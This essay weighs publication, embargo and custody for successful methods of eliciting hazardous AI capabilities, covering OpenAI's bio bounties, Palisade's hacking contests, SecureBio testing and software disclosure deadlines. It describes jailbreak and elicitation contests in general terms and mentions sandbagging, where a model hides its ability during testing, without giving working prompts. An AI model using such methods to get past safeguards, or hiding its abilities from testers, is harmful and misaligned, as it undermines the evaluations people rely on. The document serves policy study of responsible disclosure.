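# Whether to disclose successful methods of eliciting hazardous AI capabilities

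## What an elicitation contest produces and why its disclosure is disputed

Capability elicitation is the practice of getting an AI model to show more of an ability than it shows by default. A tester may write a better prompt, give the model tools, run it in software that lets it work through a task in many steps, or train it further. Developers, governments and independent groups use elicitation to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the models, but outsiders also do some of it through contests, bounty programmes that pay for successes, and red teams, which attack a system to expose its weaknesses. The material a successful outsider produces is evidence about the model, but it may also help an attacker. People in the field disagree about whether to publish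 it, delay publication or keep it secret.

### Why developers turn to outsiders

A developer that tests its own model finds out what its own staff could get it to do, which can be much less than it is capable of. Some well-documented cases come from computer security. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites a Meta test that reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory-error task, which Google's Project Zero then raised to 100% and 76% with simple changes to the software around the model. On a public set of hacking exercises, the first published result for GPT-4o was at most 40%, but a team that included Petrov and Volkov got the same model to 92% after five weeks of work.

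In March 2025 the two researchers' organisation, Palisade Research, opened a hacking competition to AI agents and human teams. It chose 20 challenges and expected an AI agent to solve about half of them, but four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four took about 500 hours to build, another took 17, and a third, Palisade's own, was an off-the-shelf coding tool with a suitable prompt. A week later, at a larger competition, the best AI agent solved 20 of 62 challenges. Palisade's best solved only 5, because Palisade had not designed its software to interact with outside machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. Someone who saw only Palisade's result would have underestimated the number of challenges an AI agent could solve by a factor of four.

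One success by an outsider can overturn a developer's low estimate, while a failed search proves much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team which finds no risk has not shown the risk to be low, since the result depends on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model could use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both sides of the disclosure dispute. It calls for more reliable ways of eliciting harmful capabilities, because current tests cannot rule such capabilities out, but adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share".

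### OpenAI's bio bounty

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) described an early form of the idea, a "safety bounty" that would reward unvetted members of the public for reporting jailbreaks or capabilities that internal tests had not found. A jailbreak is an elicitation method that gets past a model's safeguards. OpenAI's earlier small trial for ChatGPT offered $20,000 worth of prizes and drew more than 1,500 submissions.

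OpenAI's later biology bounty is much more closed. OpenAI set out its terms in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), and in the July 2026 notice that made the bounty a standing private programme (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date | Model in scope | Questions one prompt must clear | Top reward | Material under the non-disclosure agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
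| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | All prompts, completions, findings and communications |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | Same wording |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in one desktop application | 5 | $25,000 | Same wording |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | Notice gives no number | $50,000 | Notice gives no detail |

Entrants try to find a universal jailbreak, a prompt that works across a wide range of harmful requests. An entrant must write a single prompt that, at the start of a fresh conversation, gets the model to answer every question on a fixed list. From the GPT-5 round onward, the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. In 2025, a team that got the model to answer all ten questions using several different prompts could earn $10,000. The 2026 terms list only smaller discretionary awards for partial success.

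Entrants apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses among them. Those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement, a requirement that has drawn criticism. The July terms, unchanged on OpenAI's public page as of late October 2026, still require the agreement but no longer specify what it covers. None of the four announcements names a winner or mentions whether an earlier round had one.

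### Jailbreaks and methods that raise performance

People use "elicitation" for both the bio bounty, which tests safeguards, and Palisade's competitions, which tested skill and awarded no points for overcoming a refusal. This causes some confusion, because success in each is evidence for a different claim.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of test. Testing a version that refuses nothing estimates the harm an attacker could do with unrestricted access, while testing the version customers use estimates whether the safeguards hold. A model with weak refusals but no dangerous ability may still be safe to deploy, though the weak refusals are a warning about the next, more capable model. If a model has dangerous ability and refuses reliably, Bowen and colleagues would allow restricted access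 through the developer's own servers but would not let anyone download the weights. A jailbreak therefore shows that a safeguard has failed, but how much that matters depends on what the model can do without the safeguard.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers both ability and refusals. The biosecurity group tested several variants of one OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. On a benchmark of evading the screening of DNA orders, a variant without biological safeguards scored 69.8%. On the same benchmark, an early variant that lacked only the outer filters refused just 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models in that configuration had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request, as the versions with full production safeguards had done throughout. There is no reason to think that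 this correction changed the model's underlying ability.

When a developer hosts a model on its own servers, it can try to train or filter against a reported jailbreak. But a technique that simply makes the model better at a task leaves no obvious defect to repair, and it may also work on other models. For example, the makers of the software behind the best AI entrant in Palisade's competitions released it openly. Their paper, *CAI* (2025), reports running it with both closed models and open-weight ones (those whose parameters anyone can download). It also reports that people who were not security professionals used the software to find six valid vulnerabilities in real bug-bounty work. Those finds helped defenders, but nothing in the software restricts it to people who report what they find.

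Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, can remove refusals, improve performance, or do both.

### Five kinds of material

An entrant who clears all five questions in the GPT-5.5 round has several pieces of information: the fact of success, a score, the general class of method, the exact prompt, and the elicited output (the model's reply). In a contest that allows further training, a fine-tuning recipe (the data, settings and procedure) replaces the prompt. The words "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" seem to cover all of these without distinction. But the value of each item varies greatly from person to person, and separating them makes much of the argument about disclosure easier to follow.

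Bostrom (2011) supplied the usual terms for the risk in *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent possibility, even one that is already public, because this saves an attacker from having to search through many others to find it.

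Even without the method, news that an elicitation attempt succeeded is very useful to a defender, who learns that a safeguard has a flaw or that an internal test underestimated the model. It gives an evaluator a counterexample to any claim that the model lacks the capability. An attacker learns that the search is worth the effort. Bostrom notes that showing something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that someone else will replicate it. This worry seems weak for jailbreaks, since Bowen and colleagues describe them as succeeding persistently across models and any serious attacker presumably assumes that one exists. It is stronger when the news reveals an ability nobody knew the model had. Bostrom also warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

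A score shows how serious a problem is, so defenders can use it to rank problems, and evaluators can use it to compare models and track them over time. SecureBio, for instance, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge on which the expert baseline is 21.6%. An attacker would use a score mainly to choose a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recognised this problem in March 2025. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* favours naming the models in a study but advises against drawing undue attention to one that is both good at producing harmful information and poorly protected.

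Disclosing the general class of method ("we gave it tools", "we fine-tuned it") lets other developers check their own models for the same weakness and helps evaluators judge how hard the testers tried. The Forum suggests that testers might publish the hours they spent or a broad principle such as tool use. Even this can be an idea hazard, because a capable attacker may be able to work out the rest. The fact that one of Palisade's entrants needed 17 hours is useful evidence for a regulator, but it would also encourage an attacker who has only a few days to spend.

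Interests conflict most over the exact prompt or recipe. A defender wants it to reproduce the failure, fix it and confirm that the fix works. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's separate bounty for ordinary software flaws pays a multiplier for high-quality reports, and that the company says a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it. An attacker also wants the prompt because it reproduces the failure without any further search, and a universal jailbreak works for many purposes.

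An evaluator needs the full procedure for a less obvious reason, which is to work out how much evidence a failed test provides. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats an elicitation procedure as a detector with two rates. Let q₁ be how often the procedure gets a positive result from a model that has the ability, and q₀ how often it gets one from a model that lacks it. Each failed attempt provides log₂[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)] bits of evidence that the ability is absent. With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.85, five failures provide 2.92 bits. If q₀ were 0.05, a single failure would provide about 3.2. To estimate q₁, someone has to run the procedure on a reference model known to have the ability, which they can't do from a one-line description.

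The remaining product is the elicited output. Specialists need to see it to judge whether the model's answer is correct and whether it is dangerous, since a confident answer may be wrong. An attacker can use a correct and detailed answer without access to any model. Output is the clearest case of a data hazard because a developer can block the prompt but cannot remove copies of the answer. Partial disclosure is possible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes a specimen question and answer with the pathogen, the modification and the steps blanked out. Readers can still see what sort of task the model faced and how hard it was compared with the rest of the test.

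### Uplift

The danger of this material depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with it than with what was already available. A bounty win does not measure uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that their reports rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with ordinary web search. Five answers to five biology questions show that the safeguards failed, but not whether a person could act on the answers or could have found them in a library.

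Disclosure calls for a narrower comparison than the one between a model and a search engine. Take an attacker who already has the model, the search engine and every method in circulation. The uplift from publishing one more method is

*P*(attack succeeds | method published) − *P*(attack succeeds | method withheld).

The second term includes the chance that the attacker independently finds the same method or another that works as well. If that chance is high, publication mostly saves the attacker time, but if it is low and the method makes something new possible, publication could be the main reason the attacker succeeds.

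### Publication, embargo and custody

The three main options for the material are publication, embargo and custody. Publication makes it available to anyone. An embargo keeps it secret until a set date or event, such as a repair. Custody keeps it secret with no set end, and a named holder decides who may see it. Palisade published its competition data, along with descriptions of several entrants' designs. OpenAI's bio bounty looks like custody by the developer, since none of its announcements gives an end date for the secrecy.

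A holder who decides against publication still has to choose whom to tell. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) refers to reaching "the right sets of actors", which could include several groups. The model's developer can try to fix the weakness, and other developers may unknowingly have the same one. Government bodies, such as the AI security institutes, can check a company's claims, and vetted researchers can replicate a result or improve on it. Telling the public would let it hold all these groups to account, but would also inform attackers.

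The answer can differ among the five kinds of material. A tester could publish the score, put the prompt under embargo and leave the output in custody. McCaslin and colleagues propose one such mixture, in which the developer leaves sensitive details out of its public report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that party.

The Forum's reporting tiers are another mixture, and they treat jailbreaks differently from methods that raise performance. High-level findings go to the public. Specific vulnerabilities go only to those responsible for dealing with them, but may be shared more widely once the developer has patched the weakness or after a preset period (the Forum's example is twelve months). Detailed techniques for enhancing a model go to trusted networks of developers, researchers and agencies, with no date for wider release.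 Many of the Forum's experts wanted these techniques made public, but according to a footnote, there was too little consensus to put them in the public tier.

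## The case for publishing the methods

People who want testers to publish elicitation methods take most of their arguments from computer security, where researchers have long disagreed about whether to announce a flaw before anyone has fixed it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how AI researchers began to borrow these arguments. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, objected that such models were not dangerous. When his team later published a similar model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but thought they were a reason for openness. As in security research, he wrote, "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible", so that researchers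 can expose misuse and guard against it.

Socher's later view is stronger than his earlier one because it requires only that publication prevent more harm than it causes, not that the published material be harmless. There are four main arguments that publication does this, and one can fail without the others failing.

### Secrecy removes the reason to repair

Repairing a flaw takes money and staff time. A developer can put off the work with little consequence until the flaw becomes public and customers can blame the developer for it. Someone who finds a flaw and wants the developer to repair it should therefore publish it.

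The full-disclosure movement in software security used this reasoning when it called on researchers to publish new vulnerabilities even before a patch existed. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) reports that most people on both sides of that dispute agreed that disclosure increases attacks. Supporters were counting on the increase to make vendors release patches sooner.

Some evidence suggests that vendors do patch faster after disclosure. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) examined how disclosure affects attackers and vendors. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) focused on vendors, using records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and from the security site SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure made a vendor with an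 unpatched flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Other work from the period is less clear. Bilge and Dumitras cite one study that concluded that disclosure improves security and another that could not find equally strong evidence in a smaller data set.

Bilge and Dumitras themselves measured the harm that followed disclosure, using records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. For vulnerabilities that were already public, they identified malicious files that exploited each one and checked the download records for when those files first appeared. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

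Part of the jump in the upper figure may come from a change of measure, because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. Attackers had also already found all 18 flaws, so the jump does not show what happens when a researcher publishes a flaw that nobody is using. A more relevant figure for that case is that 42% of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited on users' computers had exploits in circulation within 30 days of disclosure.

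In software, full disclosure seems to lead to faster patches but also to more attacks. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how quickly users install the patches. Bilge and Dumitras had no field data on this, so they asked for some.

An AI developer that runs a bounty has at least shown that it wants to hear about failures, so it may need less pressure than a reluctant software vendor. But the non-disclosure agreement in OpenAI's bio bounty leaves entrants no way to apply pressure afterwards. The secrecy has no announced end, so an entrant whose jailbreak still works a year later can't warn anyone else. Some jailbreakers instead post working prompts online as soon as they find them. Anyone who does this on principle has to stay out of the bounty, and if those people are unusually skilled, the developer gets a weaker test.

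### Defenders can do more with the same knowledge

Publication gives attackers and defenders the same information. But many more people want to protect a widely used system than to attack it, and the defenders have more money, more staff and better access to the system. If they also act on the information faster, publication leaves the attackers worse off.

Shevlane and Dafoe attribute a version of this argument to the legal scholar Peter Swire, who applied it to open-source software. He argued that flaws in such software are hard to keep secret anyway, and that programmers who learn of a flaw improve the code. A team at the University of Washington reasoned similarly when it published the code for Grover, a model it had built to write fake news, so that others could prepare defences.

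The Grover team's results also show a limit to the argument. When the researchers filtered Grover's articles through a detector, those that got past it were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find vulnerabilities in open-source software and write patches for them without human help. To enter the final and accept prizes, a team had to agree to release its system afterwards under a recognised open-source licence (DARPA, 2024).

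DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities the organisers had planted, and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Four teams released their systems that day, and DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said that "we are immediately making these tools available for cyber defenders". DARPA has since announced that all seven are available. At a briefing reported by CyberScoop, Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, gave a further reason for releasing the systems, saying that other people could experiment with them and improve them.

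Trail of Bits, which placed second, wanted people without a competition budget to be able to use its system, Buttercup. *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) announced a version that runs on an ordinary laptop, with AI costs that a single project could afford, alongside the versions that had competed in the semifinal and final. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive later reported that the released systems cost much less to run than Anthropic's Claude Mythos and could help far more infrastructure providers, businesses and independent developers.

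The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA published the method but held back these vulnerabilities, the most dangerous output, until the maintainers of the affected software had been told and had a chance to deal with them.

DARPA's challenge is a favourable case for publication because the same system that finds a software flaw can often write the patch. A method that makes a model better at designing a pathogen does not also provide a vaccine. Even in software, DARPA's figures measure what the systems can find and repair, not who has used those systems since.

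### Capable attackers already have the method

If anyone able to carry out a serious attack can also find the method, or get it from someone who has, they learn nothing new when it is published. Defenders who had not thought to look for it do, so secrecy would mostly keep the method from defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe report that Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, built and published their own version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the original. The students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that partial publication was futile.

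Bilge and Dumitras's data also offer some support. Attackers had exploited the 18 vulnerabilities in the study for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for as long as 30 months. The exploitation of 11 of the 18 appears not to have been publicly known. Publication can also disadvantage attackers who already have a method. Bilge and Dumitras note that some buyers of secret exploits pay in instalments, on the condition that the vendor has not released a patch.

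But the same data weaken the argument in another way. Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities turned up on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. A few attackers had the method and used it sparingly, and the large increase came after everyone else could learn of it. So the most capable attackers may already have a method that most others lack.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue more generally that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply a method but not enough to discover it. Rebuilding something from a paper takes less skill than inventing it, so the students' success does not show that they would have invented GPT-2. Ready-made code extends the zone to people with very little skill, and an exact jailbreak prompt probably does too, because the user only has to paste it.

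They also reject a popular variant of the argument, that withholding a method is pointless because another researcher will publish it soon. If every researcher reasons this way, every method will be published. They think a researcher should instead ask which decision would be best if everyone in the field made it.

### Outsiders should be able to check claims about danger

Governments and customers act on a developer's announcement that a model is safe or too dangerous to release, but the developer has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Outsiders can't properly check the claim without knowing how the testers got their result, so whoever makes such a claim in public should publish the method too.

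Open material from the AI Cyber Challenge let researchers examine how the competing systems worked, whereas DARPA's announcement gave only the scores. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the competition using the teams' design documents, source code and execution traces. The analysis is not fully independent, because some of its authors are researchers at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind the winning team, but other people can now repeat it.

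This argument is incomplete, because a government institute or a vetted laboratory could check a claim without everyone being able to check it. Advocates of full publication need a further premise, such as that the developer would choose lenient checkers or that the public would have no reason to trust those it chose.

OpenAI designed the rules of a contest for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, so that entrants' findings could be checked. OpenAI's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025) offered ten prizes of $50,000 and attracted 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions. Each team could report up to five problems and had to supply the prompts, the model's outputs and a way to reproduce each result. Reproducibility was one of the five judging criteria. Entrants kept their findings in private datasets until the deadline, and the organisers encouraged them to release their tools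 as open source. An entrant called ndurner, who received an honourable mention, published a report that contains or links to the exact prompts, random seeds and code.

The contest did not apply this openness to the most hazardous material. Its nine suggested topics included deception, sabotage, data leaks and "sandbagging", in which a model hides its ability during a test. They did not include biology or chemistry, although the rules did not expressly exclude either. The rules barred entrants from retraining the model or altering its weights, which ruled out fine-tuning recipes.

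Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported that before releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI itself fine-tuned them to maximise their biological and cyber abilities, to estimate the most harm an adversary could do with them. According to an OpenAI researcher, the fine-tuned models performed worse than o3, an existing OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of capability.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) opened applications for the closed biology bounty on August 25, 2025, the day before the open contest on gpt-oss-20b ended. OpenAI probably ran the biology contest in secret because it considers biology too dangerous to publish. Ease of repair can't explain the difference, because OpenAI can change GPT-5 on its own servers but can't recall copies of gpt-oss-20b, which it released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to the model card. If ease of repair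 had been the reason, the closed contest should have covered the open-weight model. The AI Cyber Challenge, the other open contest, dealt only with software, so neither open contest is much of a precedent for publishing hazardous biology.

### When users cannot install a fix

The most serious objection to borrowing from software security is that software is unusually easy to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publication helps attackers and defenders. The benefit to either side depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

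Software vulnerabilities meet nearly all the conditions that favor disclosure. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe think these facts make a reasonable case for disclosure, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

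Other fields lack one or more of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Research on making a virus helps defenders much less if nobody can develop a vaccine for it. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour defend against one.

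Shevlane and Dafoe place much AI misuse closer to these cases than to software, because the weakness is often in ordinary social life. Their example is criminals who used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no one can patch. They "tentatively" conclude that publishing AI research worsens misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

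Advocates of publication can accept this framework and still dispute how it applies to jailbreaks. One of its factors is whether someone can impose a solution centrally, as when a company changes the code of its website. The developer of a hosted model can likewise change the model or its filters once for every user. That should be easier than repairing the desktop software that Bilge and Dumitras studied, because a typical Windows user then had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms and often delayed updating. Shevlane and Dafoe were also writing in 2020, mainly about text and speech generators whose ordinary use was the danger. A jailbreak exploits a fault in a safeguard, which makes it more like a software vulnerability.

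Advocates can add that Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of open research, including scientific progress and some public view of what happens inside AI laboratories, and say these could outweigh a net loss in security. This argument is more persuasive for a method that enables spam than for one that helps someone cause an epidemic.

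The comparison with a website works only if developers can repair jailbreaks, which is disputed. It does not extend to open-weight models, to methods that improve performance without exploiting a fault, or to dangerous answers that someone has already copied. Even for a hosted model, only the developer needs the exact prompt to make the repair. The main remaining reason to tell everyone else before the repair is to put pressure on the developer, and a fixed deadline for publication might do that without giving attackers the prompt first.

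## The case for a time-limited embargo

Under a time-limited embargo, a tester tells the developer about a method first and tells the public later, on a date set in advance. The developer gets time to repair the weakness, and the approaching date gives it a reason to use that time.

The idea of a time-limited embargo comes from software security. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010) describes what most security researchers then did instead of full disclosure. They reported a flaw privately to the vendor, the vendor typically dealt with it "at some later date", and they published the details then or afterwards. A slow vendor could therefore delay publication. Many later policies keep the private report but limit how long the researcher must wait before publishing.

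### From report to publication

The whole process is usually called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The *CERT Guide to CVD*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), defines it as gathering information from the people who find vulnerabilities, coordinating how the interested parties share it, and disclosing the vulnerabilities and their remedies to those parties and the public. CERT/CC has done this work since it was founded in 1988.

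The finder of a flaw first reports it to the vendor or, if necessary, to a third-party coordinator. The vendor should acknowledge the report, but some never answer. The AI developer Anthropic addresses this in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, its policy on software bugs that it finds with its own models. Under the March 2026 version, if a maintainer had not replied within 30 days, Anthropic would aim to pass the report to an outside coordinator, and it would publish when the deadline expired.

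According to CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell*, the next step is triage, in which an analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against other pending reports. The vendor then develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch.

The same flaw may exist in other companies' products, often because they share code, so someone has to warn those companies before the details come out. Anthropic's policy is to notify affected parties and give every maintainer the information it needs before such a finding becomes public. A coordinator is especially useful here because the researcher then does not have to track down every affected company alone. In CERT/CC's diagram of the process, the coordinator is in contact with the reporter, the vendor and the organisations that run the software.

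In CERT/CC's older list of phases, deployment comes after public awareness, because users have to hear about a patch before they install it. Many policies therefore keep the technical details secret for a further period after the patch is released. Willis (2021) announced a version of this for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met the deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before sharing the details, so that users could install the patch.

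Some information can come out much earlier. Since July 2025, Project Zero has kept a public list, *Reporting Transparency*, of the bugs it has reported. Each entry gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical detail. On October 30, 2026, for example, Project Zero reported several bugs to Apple with a deadline of January 28, 2027. Anyone can see that Apple has bugs to fix and when the deadline is, but attackers learn little more than which product to study.

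### Choosing the deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a software vulnerability should be kept secret. A "social planner", which could be a body like CERT/CC, decides how long to protect the vendor from disclosure, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. The planner wants to minimise the cost to society, but the vendor considers only its own costs, so it typically patches later than would be best for society.

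A much simplified version with invented numbers shows how a deadline can correct this. Let τ be the day the vendor releases a patch and *T* the day the planner publishes the flaw. Faster work costs more, so a patch on day τ costs the vendor 3,600/τ. Users lose 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers may find it for themselves, and 9 units a day once it is public but unpatched. All losses stop when the patch arrives. The users' total loss is therefore

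*L* = τ, if the patch arrives by day *T*

*L* = *T* + 9(τ − *T*), if it arrives later.

Suppose the vendor bears a quarter of this loss, for instance because angry customers leave. The vendor then chooses τ to minimise 3,600/τ + *L*/4. The planner knows this and chooses *T* to minimise 3,600/τ + *L*.

| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
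| None | Day 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Day 30 | Day 40 | 90 | 120 | 210 |
| Day 0 | Day 40 | 90 | 360 | 450 |

The vendor takes 120 days to patch the flaw if it has no deadline. If the deadline falls between day 40 and day 120, it patches on that day, because finishing earlier would cost more than it saved and finishing later would expose its customers to many more attacks. A deadline of day 60 is best for society. If the deadline is day 30, the vendor misses it, and the flaw is public and unpatched for ten days. Immediate publication also leads to a patch on day 40, but causes much larger losses than the 30-day deadline.

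In the full model, the planner also shortens the protected period to make the vendor work faster, and sometimes the patch and the disclosure arrive together. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* considers one further complication, among others, which is that users may be less willing to install a poor patch. In the model, a longer protected period does not always lead to a better patch, though a vendor might argue that it needs the time to write a good one.

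The second complication is that some users may be able to protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. This gives the planner more leverage, so the planner shortens the period further. But society can end up worse off, because the users who protect themselves harm those who can't. Hazardous AI methods raise a similar problem. A company that learns of a jailbreak can stop using the model, but that doesn't protect the people an attacker might harm with the model's help.

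The case for a deadline depends on several assumptions. The vendor has to believe that publication will happen, and attacks on its users have to hurt it enough for it to care. Disclosure also has to increase those attacks, as Bilge and Dumitras found it does. The most important assumption is that the vendor can make a repair at all. If it can't, publication in the simplified model only raises users' losses permanently from 1 unit a day to 9, so the planner should never publish.

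### Shorter deadlines for software bugs

In November 2026, two organisations that report large numbers of software bugs announced shorter deadlines. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) describes the larger change, by Project Zero, which has dropped the extra 30 days and will now publish each bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has patched it. The deadline will fall to 60 days in early February 2027 and to 30 days in early January 2028.

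Project Zero gave three reasons, all connected with large language models. First, attackers can find bugs faster, so someone hostile is more likely to discover one during the embargo. Second, attackers can turn a patch into a working attack faster, because the patch reveals where the bug was. Keeping the details secret for another month therefore protects few people and may give others a false sense of safety. Third, Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

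Anthropic is making a similar change, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. For vulnerabilities Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027, vendors will have 30 days to fix those of high or critical severity and 45 days to fix the rest, down from 90 days for both under the March 2026 policy. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, instead of 45, and will turn to an outside coordinator if a vendor doesn't respond within 15 days. Vendors will still have seven days to fix bugs that attackers are already exploiting.

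These deadlines apply to bugs that Anthropic finds in other people's software. They don't cover jailbreaks of Anthropic's own models, or generally anything that outside researchers report to Anthropic, so someone who jailbreaks Claude can't cite the policy to claim a right to publish after 30 days.

ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the old deadlines assumed fixes "moved at human speed" and that two people were unlikely to find the same bug. Anthropic now sees more bugs being rediscovered, and AI models can help write the fixes.

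The simplified model shows why both changes favour a shorter deadline. If attackers find secret bugs more often, so that users lose 4 units a day before publication instead of 1, the best deadline falls from day 60 to day 40. A patch on day 30 would be better still for society, but the planner can't get one because this vendor would take until day 40 even if the bug were already public. If AI tools also cut the cost of a patch to a quarter, the best deadline falls to day 20. A shorter deadline therefore makes sense if vendors can work faster, but otherwise it may only leave users exposed.

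Vendors raised this objection when Project Zero consulted them. They worried that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers while vendors were still improving their patching process. Some also thought a harsh deadline would make them fix the bugs Project Zero reported before more severe ones, or that vendors with no hope of meeting it would stop trying. Project Zero introduced the shorter deadlines in stages in response. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, still expects that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

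The amount of work is certainly large. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by November 2, 2026, and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, about one in eight. Some of the reports were probably too recent for a patch, so that share does not show how many maintainers miss a deadline.

Reporters also find it hard to keep to a deadline when vendors miss it. VulnCheck, a security company, complained earlier in 2026 that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious bugs that were already past the limit. The extension may well have been better for users than publishing the bugs. But a vendor that expects an extension has less reason to hurry, which weakens the case for having a deadline.

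OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers bugs OpenAI finds in other companies' software, sets no date for publication. OpenAI will usually wait for the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent in some circumstances, such as when attackers are exploiting the bug or the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence. This lets OpenAI consider each case on its merits, but a vendor can't tell how long it has, and OpenAI has to justify each decision to publish without consent.

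### Applying the process to AI models

Anthropic argued in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers should tell each other about significant risks they discover and how to reduce them, as firms do with software flaws. This would help other developers protect their models, but it would not by itself give outside testers a way to report a flaw or a date when they could publish it.

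*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) explains why the process for disclosing software vulnerabilities needs changes for AI. A software vulnerability usually has a clear remedy, whereas a flaw in a model may require retraining or a new design. Models are also expected to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer tells the developer little. In the paper's example of a spam filter, a report that one unwanted email got through is of little use, but one that describes an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. For a dangerous AI capability, the report most useful to the developer is therefore also the one that would most help an attacker.

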